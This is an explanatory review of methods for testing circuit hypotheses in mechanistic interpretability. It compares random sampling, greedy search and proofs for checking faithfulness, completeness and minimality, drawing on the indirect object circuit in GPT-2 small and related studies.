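# Random sampling versus adversarial search for testing circuit hypotheses

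## Circuit hypotheses and what a test can vary

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks. Networks learn their behaviour from data and nobody writes their internal steps, so researchers have to work those steps out after training. A common approach is to choose one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that a given circuit explains a behaviour on a stated set of inputs, sometimes with a stated role for each part (for instance, that one part copies names).

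Circuit hypotheses are easier to propose than to check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, criticizes researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions and lists convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Researchers can test a hypothesis on randomly sampled cases, search for a case that breaks it, or try to prove that no such case exists.

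### Networks as graphs

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numerical results, called activations. Researchers can draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component into another. They choose what counts as a component. In image networks it is often a filter, a small pattern detector that slides across the picture. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the usual components are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A finer graph has a node for every neuron inside the MLP blocks. This choice greatly affects the size of the problem. The language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

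All the heads and blocks of a transformer read from one running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. Any component can therefore influence any later one, and the graph has edges between distant layers.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. The circuit is meant to explain how the model does indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

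A circuit cannot run on its own because its parts depend on input from the rest of the model. The researcher therefore runs the whole model, lets the circuit's parts compute as usual, and replaces the output of every other part with a value that carries no information about the current input. This replacement is called ablation, or knockout. Below, M is the full model and C is the circuit run in this way.

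### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation methods differ in what they put in place of the overwritten output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input, called the patch input.

In a toy model, components A and B both feed a final node, which computes the score max(0, A + B − 10). The hypothesis is that the circuit consists of A and the final node, and that B is irrelevant. On three reference inputs, B outputs 6, 10 and 14. On the test input, A outputs 2 and B outputs 10, so the full model's score is 2.

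| Ablation of B | Value put in | Circuit's score | Gap from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Resample, first patch input | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Resample, second patch input | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Resample, third patch input | 14 | 6 | 4 |

The circuit fails under zero ablation because the final node relies on B's mean value of about 10, even though that mean does not depend on the input. It passes under mean ablation, which preserves this value. Resampling also preserves B's variation around the mean, which produces a gap of 2 on average and 4 at worst.

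Wang and colleagues cited the first of these effects as their reason for avoiding zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on an earlier one's average output, and zero ablation gave them noisy results. They used mean ablation, which removes what varies across the reference set and preserves what is constant, so the choice of reference set matters. Every sentence in their task repeats one of its two names, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is a large part of the answer. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

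*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, contains the main argument for resampling. It interprets the claim that a component is irrelevant as meaning that the component's output carries no useful information about which input the model received. The model may still need that output to have its normal range and spread. An output taken from a random other input keeps that range and spread but has no link to the current input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds other variants, including one that replaces the output with a constant tuned by optimisation. The choice of variant affects results considerably. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation, while zero ablation made the larger models collapse almost completely.

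All of these methods change the circuit's usual context, since its parts now compute on partly replaced inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and found that it can reverse the ranking of two circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic discovery methods had produced for four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score under resampling matched the model's answers less often on fresh inputs.

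### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also supplied the three criteria that most later work uses. They first define performance, F, as the average logit difference over the input set. The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one (here, the other name). F(C) is this average when the circuit runs alone, and F(M) is the average for the full model.

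Faithfulness is then measured by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which is small for a faithful circuit. Because F is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model scores 4 on every input, and the circuit scores 8 on half of them and 0 on the other half, the gap is zero even though the circuit is wrong on every input. Many researchers prefer to compare the two outputs on each input using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel.

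A circuit can agree with the full model on every input and still omit part of the mechanism, as Wang and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose a model M contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that share no parts. Each chain can find the answer alone, and an OR operation joins them, so the model succeeds if either chain does. If F scores success as 1 and failure as 0, a researcher who has found only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = F(M) = 1, a faithfulness gap of zero, even though the explanation is missing C₂, which is half of the mechanism.

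Removing the same parts from both sides exposes the omission. Take C₁ out of the circuit and nothing remains, so the score is 0. Take C₁ out of the full model and C₂ carries on, so the score is still 1. Completeness generalises this check. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. Faithfulness is the special case in which K is empty. The larger circuit that contains both chains passes for every K, because circuit and model then lose exactly the same machinery.

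Minimality is the demand that every part of the circuit be necessary. The obvious check is to remove a part and see whether performance falls, but redundancy spoils it: in the circuit with both chains, no single removal has any effect. Wang and colleagues therefore allow a preparatory knockout. A part v counts as necessary if there is some set K of other parts for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

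is large. For a part of C₁, let K be the whole of C₂. With C₂ gone, removing v takes the score from 1 to 0.

Later authors use "minimality" differently. In *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, it is simply the number of edges kept. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin with any pass-or-fail test of faithfulness and define four grades:

- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one part whose removal makes it fail.
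- **Locally minimal:** removing any single part makes it fail.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of parts makes it fail.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no smaller circuit passes.

Their toy example shows the difference between the second grade and the third. One part of a circuit outputs the correct bit, and two others both output the same irrelevant bit. The circuit combines the three outputs by XOR, so the two irrelevant bits cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both irrelevant parts leaves only the correct bit, so the circuit still works.

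These definitions conflict with completeness. If faithfulness is the only requirement and smaller is better, C₁ alone beats C₁ and C₂ together, so the search for a compact circuit discards the redundant C₂. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, derive the general rule that the smallest faithful circuit keeps every input to an AND but only one input to each OR. They measure completeness with a single removal, deleting the circuit from the model and requiring the behaviour to collapse. C₁ alone fails this test because C₂ preserves the behaviour. But an incomplete circuit that contains only one input to an AND can pass, because deleting that input is enough to break the AND.

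### What an incomplete explanation leaves out

The second chain in the OR example runs all the time, but a backup component takes over only when the usual components fail or are removed. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small after knocking out the heads that normally write the answer. A backup contributes little on an ordinary run, so a circuit without it can look perfectly faithful.

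Leaving out an inhibitor, a component that pushes against the right answer, has the opposite effect and makes a circuit look stronger than the mechanism is. Suppose the main components add 5 to the score, a minor helper adds 1 and an inhibitor subtracts 1. The full model scores 5, and so does a circuit with only the main components, because the two omissions cancel. Redwood Research describes a likely origin for inhibitors. A model may use a rule of thumb that holds only sometimes, along with other components that suppress the rule where it fails. On a test set where the rule always holds, the suppressing components only lower the score, so their omission goes unnoticed.

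Other components may act only on rare inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that many of the inputs on which the circuit for indirect object identification performed worst involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in these, though they did not identify those components.

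The last kind of gap is a wrong label on the right component. If two features always occur together in the data, a detector for one looks the same as a detector for the other. Running the circuit alone cannot reveal the mistake, because the circuit computes the same thing however its parts are labeled. Revealing it requires finding or building inputs in which one feature occurs without the other. Wang and colleagues did this for a group of heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. They altered the name and its position separately, and showed that the heads carry both signals and that position has the greater effect.

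### The four things a test can vary

A test can vary the inputs, the replacement values, the set of removed parts or the hypothesis itself. For each, a researcher can average over random draws, search for the worst case or try to prove a bound.

| What varies | Average over random draws | Search for the worst case | Proof for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mean gap over sampled inputs | The input with the largest gap | A limit on the gap for every input in a region |
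| Replacement values | Mean gap over random patch inputs | The patch input that disturbs the circuit most | A limit for every value the removed parts can take on a region of inputs |
| Removed subsets | Mean incompleteness score over random sets K | A set K built up to make the score as large as possible | A check of every subset, or a bound that covers them all |
| The hypothesis | Comparison with random circuits of the same size | The rival or refinement that changes the verdict most | Proof that no smaller circuit passes, or that the same circuit emerges when the data change slightly |

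The three columns describe the same gap in different ways. Random draws estimate its typical size. A search gives a lower limit on the worst case, since the true worst case may be worse than any example found. A proof gives an upper limit. The typical gap and the worst case can differ greatly when failures are rare. If a circuit fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will miss the failure about 90% of the time. Even over the whole input set, a gap of 10 on those inputs raises the average by only 0.001.

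Hadad and colleagues state the bound explicitly for inputs and for replacement values. Their first guarantee fixes the replacement values and requires that the outputs of the circuit and the model differ by no more than a tolerance δ for every input within a small distance of some chosen examples. Their second fixes the examples and lets the replacement values vary over everything the removed components could output on a region of inputs. A circuit can satisfy one guarantee and violate the other. Such a guarantee, called a certificate, covers every point in its region but none outside it.

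uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso varied both at once by sampling. They crossed 1,000 inputs with 1,000 patch inputs and examined the worst of the million pairs. This is a mild form of search, since chance decides which cases enter the pool. Adversarial search in the full sense uses optimisation to construct the case.

The number of subsets a test could remove doubles with each part added to the circuit. A circuit of ten parts has 1,024 subsets, and a computer can try them all. The 26-head circuit described by Wang and colleagues has about 67 million, each of which would need a run over the whole input set.

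Varying the hypothesis is the least familiar of the four, and Li and Subramani's results show why the choice of alternative matters. They compared knocking out a task's circuit with knocking out a random set of components of the same size and type. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage, which suggests that the method had found something real. But for circuits made of heads and blocks, knocking out other tasks' circuits hurt performance almost as much as knocking out the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one discovery method and 5.4 under another.

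Redwood Research proposes a stronger version, in which an adversary can make the hypothesis more specific in whichever way most changes its score. If the hypothesis leaves out an important mechanism, the adversary can add it, and the score will change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers provable guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

### What to write down before testing

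A result means little until the researcher has specified four things, preferably before seeing any scores. One is the set of inputs on which the hypothesis should hold, which can be defined by sentence templates and word lists or as a region around chosen examples.

The ablation takes more specifying than its name suggests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six separate choices:

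- how finely the graph divides the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- which word positions to overwrite;
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

The second choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different combinations of choices, and scores for the same circuit varied considerably between combinations.

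The score needs an exact formula, including the order of operations. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they computed the share of the logit difference recovered on each input and then averaged the shares than when they averaged the logit differences first.

Finally, a test needs a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as agreement. Wang and colleagues ask only that the gaps be "small". Their own circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 against a model score of 3.56, or 13%, but they set no threshold for deciding whether that passes. A tolerance also defines a counterexample as an input, replacement value or removed set on which circuit and model disagree by more than the allowed amount. The test must specify whether the tolerance applies to the average or to every single case, because a circuit with an average gap of 0.1 may still be off by 5 on one input.

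## Knocking out parts of a circuit: random draws, whole classes and greedy search

Wang and colleagues tested the completeness of their circuit in three ways and got conflicting results. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the circuit's score stayed fairly close to the full model's. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up the removed set one head at a time, and found sets that made the two scores differ by as much as 3.09, when the full model's score is only 3.56.

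### The circuit and its seven classes of heads

The test sentences come from 15 templates, filled at random with first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The circuit on its own recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

The hypothesis is that the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In the example with Mary and John, John occurs twice, which leaves Mary. The 26 heads fall into seven classes.

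| Class | Heads | Role | Circuit's score without the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Store each word's identity at the position after it | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before | 0.60 |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 0.24 |
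| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing | not given |

The last column comes from an appendix in which the intact circuit scores 2.62. The faithfulness gap of 0.46 would put it at 3.10, so the two figures probably come from different runs, and the column is mainly useful for comparing classes with each other. (The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28 heads, where the full paper has 26.)

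The completeness tests cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place in both the circuit and the model. These blocks matter to the task. In a separate check, knocking out every MLP block after the first lowered the model's logit difference to −1.1, meaning it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A completeness test compares the circuit and the model after the same parts are removed from both, so it can't test parts that are never removed.

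### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues found the heads with a method they call path patching. To test whether a head feeds the output directly, they run the model on a normal sentence but replace the head's direct contribution to the output with the one it would make on a sentence with three unrelated names. They keep all other heads at their normal values, so the change cannot travel through them. If the logit difference drops, the head was supplying part of the answer.

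This turned up three heads that clearly helped, the name movers, and two that clearly hurt, the negative name movers. Most kinds of head seemed to exist in several copies, so the team wanted to know whether they had missed any. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed only slightly before now contributed the most to the answer. The negative name movers also pushed against the answer less than before, and one of them now pushed slightly in its favour. So the backup heads only partly explain why the drop was as small as 5%.

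Wang and colleagues classed as backup heads the eight heads that had an effect above 2% after the knockout and did not already belong to another class. They call this cut-off arbitrary but report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Four of the eight closely resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

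It is unclear why a model would have such spare parts. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as a possible cause but did not test this. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, which would favor a model that can cope with missing components.

### Three ways of choosing what to remove

The incompleteness score |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is defined for every subset K of the circuit, which is far too many to try. Wang and colleagues sampled K in three ways:

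- **Random sets.** They drew ten subsets uniformly, so that each head had an even chance of removal.
- **Whole classes.** They removed one class at a time, such as all the name movers. The circuit should then do badly because it has lost a key step, while the model may still do well if it has substitutes elsewhere.
- **Greedy search.** They built K up head by head, aiming for a high score.

They describe every score from the first two methods as small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But they use "small" loosely. Without the name movers, the model still scores about 3.4 and the circuit scores 2.11 by the appendix's figures. The gap would be about 1.3, more than a third of the model's score, though some of it comes from the lower starting score in the appendix.

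The worst set found by greedy search produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues list four of the greedy sets, each with four to seven heads from several classes. The team could not tell from these sets what the circuit was missing.

All four sets do, however, contain at least one induction head and at least one previous token head. Four random sets of the same sizes would all contain a previous token head only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the model has other ways of noticing a repeated name that the circuit leaves out. But a pattern spotted after the fact in four sets is weak evidence, and it could be a by-product of how the search picks heads.

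### The greedy search step by step

The appendix sets out the procedure:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw k heads at random from those still in the circuit. Wang and colleagues used k = 10 for the 26-head circuit.
3. For each of these candidates, measure how much the circuit's score changes when that head goes too.
4. Add the candidate with the largest change to K.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

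They ran this ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, chosen from both the intermediate and final sets. The runs differ because of the random draw in step 2.

The paper contradicts itself about what the search maximises. The main text describes a search for the largest incompleteness score, which would mean choosing the head v that maximises

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(M \ (K ∪ {v}))|.

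The rule printed in the appendix maximises something else:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

This second expression picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit, whether or not the full model also changes, because it doesn't involve the full model.

For example, suppose the circuit and the model both score 3. Head a has no substitute anywhere, so removing it takes both scores to 0. Head b has a substitute outside the circuit, so removing it takes the circuit to 1 and leaves the model at 3. The printed rule chooses head a, because removing it changes both scores by 3, even though it leaves no gap between them. The rule in the main text chooses head b, which leaves a gap of 2. After removing head a, the search is also stuck, because the model has already failed and can no longer outperform the circuit.

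If the appendix describes what the team actually ran, they used the incompleteness score only at the end, to select the best five sets. A search aimed directly at the gap might then have found worse cases with the same effort. Either way, the worst case is at least 3.09.

Ten runs of the search, with ten rounds each, would take about 1,000 evaluations of the circuit, plus 100 of the model to score the resulting sets, whereas an exhaustive test would need 67 million evaluations of each. Optimizing the gap directly would also require running the model for every candidate, which roughly doubles the computation.

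Greedy search can also miss heads that matter only when removed together. Suppose the circuit contains two interchangeable heads and the model has a third one outside the circuit. Removing either of the two changes nothing, because the other does the same job. Removing both opens a gap between the circuit and the model, which still has the third head. Greedy search evaluates one removal at a time, so neither head stands out as a first choice, though the search may still find the pair by chance.

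### Why ten random draws are a weak test

Drawing a subset of the 26 heads uniformly at random removes 13 heads on average, and rarely fewer than 8 or more than 18. The greedy search found sets of seven heads or fewer. Only 1.4% of all subsets are that small, so ten random draws have about a 14% chance of including even one.

Removing half the circuit at random usually damages several classes at once, and the chance that all four S-inhibition heads survive is one in 16. The model needs many of the same heads, so it can fail along with the circuit. Both scores are then low and the gap between them is small, so the circuit passes even if it is incomplete.

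A gap often appears only under particular conditions. If it appeared only when all three name movers were knocked out and all four S-inhibition heads were intact, one random draw in 128 would meet both conditions on average. Ten draws would have less than an 8% chance of finding the gap.

Drawing smaller sets would help. There are only 2,951 ways to remove one, two or three of the 26 heads, so testing them all would take a few times as much compute as the greedy search. This would include the set of three name movers, but not the larger sets that Wang and colleagues report.

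Chen and colleagues measured how much the results of a random test can vary. They ran circuit discovery five times with different random seeds, drew random sets K of two to five nodes, and recorded the average incompleteness score and its standard deviation. For circuits from ACDC, a discovery method that removes connections one by one, the score was 1.8 ± 1.2 with ten sets and 1.2 ± 0.6 with thirty. With five sets, the standard deviation was larger than the score.

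They prefer to delete the whole circuit from the model in a single removal, which gave a corresponding figure of 1.3 ± 0.13. The two numbers measure different things, since a high value is good in the second test and bad in the first. The second test is more stable and, because it uses only one choice of K, has no sampling error from the choice of sets, but it gives no information about any other set.

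### A worse circuit for comparison

Wang and colleagues built a deliberately naive version of the circuit to see whether the tests could distinguish a good circuit from a poor one. Its 13 heads are the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It leaves out the backup and negative name movers.

The naive circuit looks better on faithfulness alone, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. This is probably because the naive circuit leaves out the negative name movers. These heads are inhibitors, so leaving them out offsets the absence of other heads. In the appendix, removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its score from 2.62 to 4.07.

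Random and class knockouts both showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model scored much higher than the circuit after the same removals. The gap is clearest without the name movers, because the naive circuit then has no heads left to copy the answer, while the model uses its backup heads and keeps 95% of its score.

The greedy search gave both circuits similarly large scores. It was the only one of the three tests to find a serious fault in the better circuit but, unlike the other two, it failed to rank the circuits.

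A circuit that has stopped working scores around zero, and the model seldom scores far above 3.56, so large gaps between their scores tend to level off near 3.56. A single well-placed omission is enough to produce a gap that large. The worst-case gap shows that some set K separates the circuit from the model, but its size is about the same whether there are ten such sets or ten million. Random draws estimate how common these sets are, and the two circuits differ in how many they have.

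The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Wang and colleagues drew five candidates per round for the naive circuit and ten for the full one. They did this to keep the amount of randomness similar in circuits of different sizes.

### Minimality and the search for a favourable set

To test whether each of the 26 heads was necessary, the same team first knocked out a set K of other heads. For most heads they took K from the head's own class, and for some they chose it more carefully by hand.

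Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The effects varied a lot:

| Head removed | Removed beforehand | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate token head | The two other duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| An induction head | The three other induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| The last name mover | The two other name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
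| One of the weakest backups | Mainly the name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 |

In the third row, removing the last name mover made the circuit slightly better, but the head still counts as necessary under the definition because the test uses the absolute change. For some of the backups, the team had to severely impair the circuit before testing the head. In the last row, the head then contributed 0.04.

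A longer search for K makes the completeness test stricter, because the circuit fails if one bad K is found, but it makes the minimality test more lenient, because a head passes if one good K is found. With a threshold as low as 1% and freedom to choose K, few heads with any connection to the task would fail the minimality test.

### Why common methods miss one half of an OR

To explain where the missing parts tend to come from, Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as a set of gates, each made up of a receiving component and the components that feed it. The receiver needs all its inputs in an AND gate, any one is enough in an OR gate, and each input contributes its own share in an ADDER gate.

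The earlier version by Chen and colleagues includes a toy model with two inputs, whose sum is x. The receiver computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER. Both inputs are 1, except that the second is 1.5 for ADDER.

| Gate | Both inputs present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
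| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Most discovery methods use noising. They start from a run on a normal sentence and replace the value of one connection at a time with its value from an altered sentence, such as one with a different name in place of the second "John". In the table, this means starting from the column with both inputs present and removing one. The AND and ADDER outputs change, but the OR output stays at 1, so neither of the OR inputs looks important.

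ACDC makes each removal permanent before trying the next. It discards the first OR input as irrelevant, which makes the second essential, so it keeps only the second. Which input survives therefore depends on the search order. Edge Pruning, which uses optimisation to choose which connections to keep, also keeps one of the two, depending on its starting values. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients while all the others are intact, and misses both.

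Denoising works in the other direction, starting from the run on the altered sentence and restoring one connection at a time. In the table, this means starting from the column with both inputs removed. Restoring either OR input brings the output back to 1, so the method finds both. But it misses the AND inputs, because restoring only one of them leaves the output at 0.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures and compare the results. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. They checked these labels in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and considerably more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage.

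They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three language tasks. Deleting a circuit found by the combined procedure damaged the model more than deleting one found by noising alone, so the combined circuits left out less of the mechanism. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer either.

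Chen and colleagues also generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For Edge Pruning on the indirect object task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, pairs found by noising alone disagreed on about 90 more connections than pairs found by the combined procedure. We would expect this if noising picks one input to each OR gate more or less at random. It also suggests an easy check, which is to run a method several times. If the circuit is noticeably different each time, the method may be choosing between interchangeable parts.

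In the indirect object circuit, OR gates mostly join heads of the same class. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name mover. AND gates tend to join different classes; for example, an induction head depends on both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR gates between induction heads would fit the idea that greedy search picks its sets because there are spare routes for detecting the repeated name, but neither team traced what takes over when those sets are removed.

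The method assumes that noising and denoising return circuits of about the same size, and it mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR when they don't. It also has no category for XOR, where an output depends on whether its inputs differ.

True backup heads are harder to find than the inputs to the OR gate in the table. Denoising finds an OR input because its value on the normal sentence carries the answer. A backup head does almost nothing on the normal sentence, so restoring its output should restore very little. Wang and colleagues found their backup heads by knocking out the name movers first, and a step like that may be unavoidable.

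### Objections to the completeness score

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván, two participants in an AI safety research training programme, argue that the formal definitions of completeness and minimality do not match what the words suggest.

Their main complaint about completeness is that the test only removes parts, whereas one would expect a test for missing components to add components and see whether the circuit improves. A high incompleteness score shows that something is wrong but not what to add. Wang and colleagues had this problem with their greedy sets. Their work on the name movers suggests they could address it by removing K from the model and then running path patching again to find the heads that have become important, but they did not report doing this for the greedy sets.

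The definition also conflates incompleteness with unfaithfulness. Since K may be empty, any unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete, even one with too many parts. In Niels and Iván's example, node A performs the task alone, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit {A, +1} gets the wrong answer, so it counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete.

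The same model shows that whether a circuit is minimal can depend on how finely a researcher divides the model into nodes. As in the XOR example from Hadad and colleagues, the circuit with all three nodes passes the minimality test, although A alone does just as well. If the researcher treats the two constants as one node, the circuit fails, because removing that node changes nothing.

These examples assume zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces a node's output with its average, so a node that always outputs +1 still contributes +1 and the problem disappears. The problem could return if the node's average differed between the reference and test sentences, as can happen in the indirect object experiments, where the two sets differ on purpose.

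Niels and Iván also point out that a circuit must contain every backup head to count as complete, even though those heads may do nothing on a normal run. They consider this requirement a debatable design choice.

The test result also depends on how components are knocked out. The companion post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* reports that the team behind the circuit first used averages over sentences from the task itself. These averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, so knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads barely changed either the circuit or the model. A completeness test with this knockout would have been far too easy to pass for those classes.

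Each F in the incompleteness score is an average over all the sentences. The companion post reports a standard deviation of about 40% for the logit difference, which the team could not explain, and says that each template probably uses a slightly different circuit. A set K could widen the gap on one template and narrow it on another, so that the overall score barely changes. Scoring each of the 15 templates separately would reveal this and would need no new runs.

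## Sampling inputs: average agreement, the worst cases and random comparison circuits

A researcher can score each input separately and look at the whole range of scores instead of averaging over test sentences. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. Even with the kind of patch inputs the circuits' discoverers had used, the worst cases were seven to fifteen times as bad as the average.

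### A million pairs of inputs

One of the three was the circuit for indirect object identification. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks, predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function will describe next.

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs at random and paired every input with every patch input. They ran the circuit with resample ablation on each pair and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

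| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The method described as adversarial only draws pairs at random and selects the worst of them, so it may miss worse cases.

The worst pairs are still useful as clues. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one patch input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", although the word does not occur in the input itself. The word must have come from the patch input through components outside the circuit, so those components can affect the answer. The team also looked for patterns across all the docstring pairs but could not confirm any statistically.

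The ten worst indirect object pairs are weak evidence for the link with romantic gifts mentioned earlier, because they contain only six different input sentences, three of which are about a basketball. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a typical woman's name and the patch sentence contains only typical men's names. The team grouped all million pairs by object and place, but not by gender. In the highest percentiles, results were especially bad for the kiss and the necklace, and for some other combinations of object and place.

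The greater-than circuit fails less severely. Its worst pairs combine a late year, such as 1694, with a patch year ending in 01. Only five two-digit completions are correct after 94, but almost all are correct after 01, so any influence from the patch input spreads the circuit's prediction over many wrong years. Still, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst pairs.

The scores are hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In the tenth-worst indirect object pair, the circuit ranks the right name first, yet the listed KL divergence is 13.35. A circuit that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would score at most 10.8. The scores may include disagreements earlier in the sentence or come from a separate calculation, so the absolute values in the table warrant some caution.

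### The same test with matched patch inputs

The researchers who found these circuits had used patch inputs that resemble the input more closely. In the indirect object task, the place and object stay the same and only the names change. In the greater-than task, the event and century stay the same. In the docstring task, only some parameter names change.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their looser pairing on the ground that the indirect object hypothesis gives place and object no role in finding the name. If that is right, changing them should do no harm. They also ran the test with a million matched pairs per task:

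| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

The averages fell by 65% to 96%, so most of the typical gap in the first run came from the looser pairing. But for the indirect object and docstring circuits, the worst cases remained serious. In all ten of the worst indirect object pairs, the circuit confidently repeated the name of the giver, while the model correctly named the other person. The evidence for the romantic pattern is also stronger here. The ten pairs contain ten different sentences, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. These are two of the eight objects in the dataset, so chance would produce two or three such sentences. The correct answers include both men's and women's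 names.

The last column can mislead because it measures how unusual a case is, not how serious it is. The worst greater-than case is 8.5 standard deviations from the mean, but its gap of 0.60 is less than half the average gap for the docstring circuit.

### What a sample size buys

A sampled maximum has no fixed relation to the true maximum, but percentiles are easier to estimate. The 95th percentile of the gap, for example, is the value that only 5% of cases exceed. A sample's 95th percentile could be too low by chance, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly higher value from the sample.

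Let *p* be the percentile, ε a small safety margin and *n* the number of independent draws. Sort the *n* gaps from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = (*p* + ε)*n*, rounded up. Call this value x̂ₚ and the true percentile xₚ. Then

Pr(x̂ₚ ≥ xₚ) = F(*k* − 1; *n*, *p*),

where F is the binomial probability that at most *k* − 1 of the *n* draws fall below the true percentile, when each does so with probability *p*. If fewer than *k* draws fall below it, the draw in position *k* must be at or above it.

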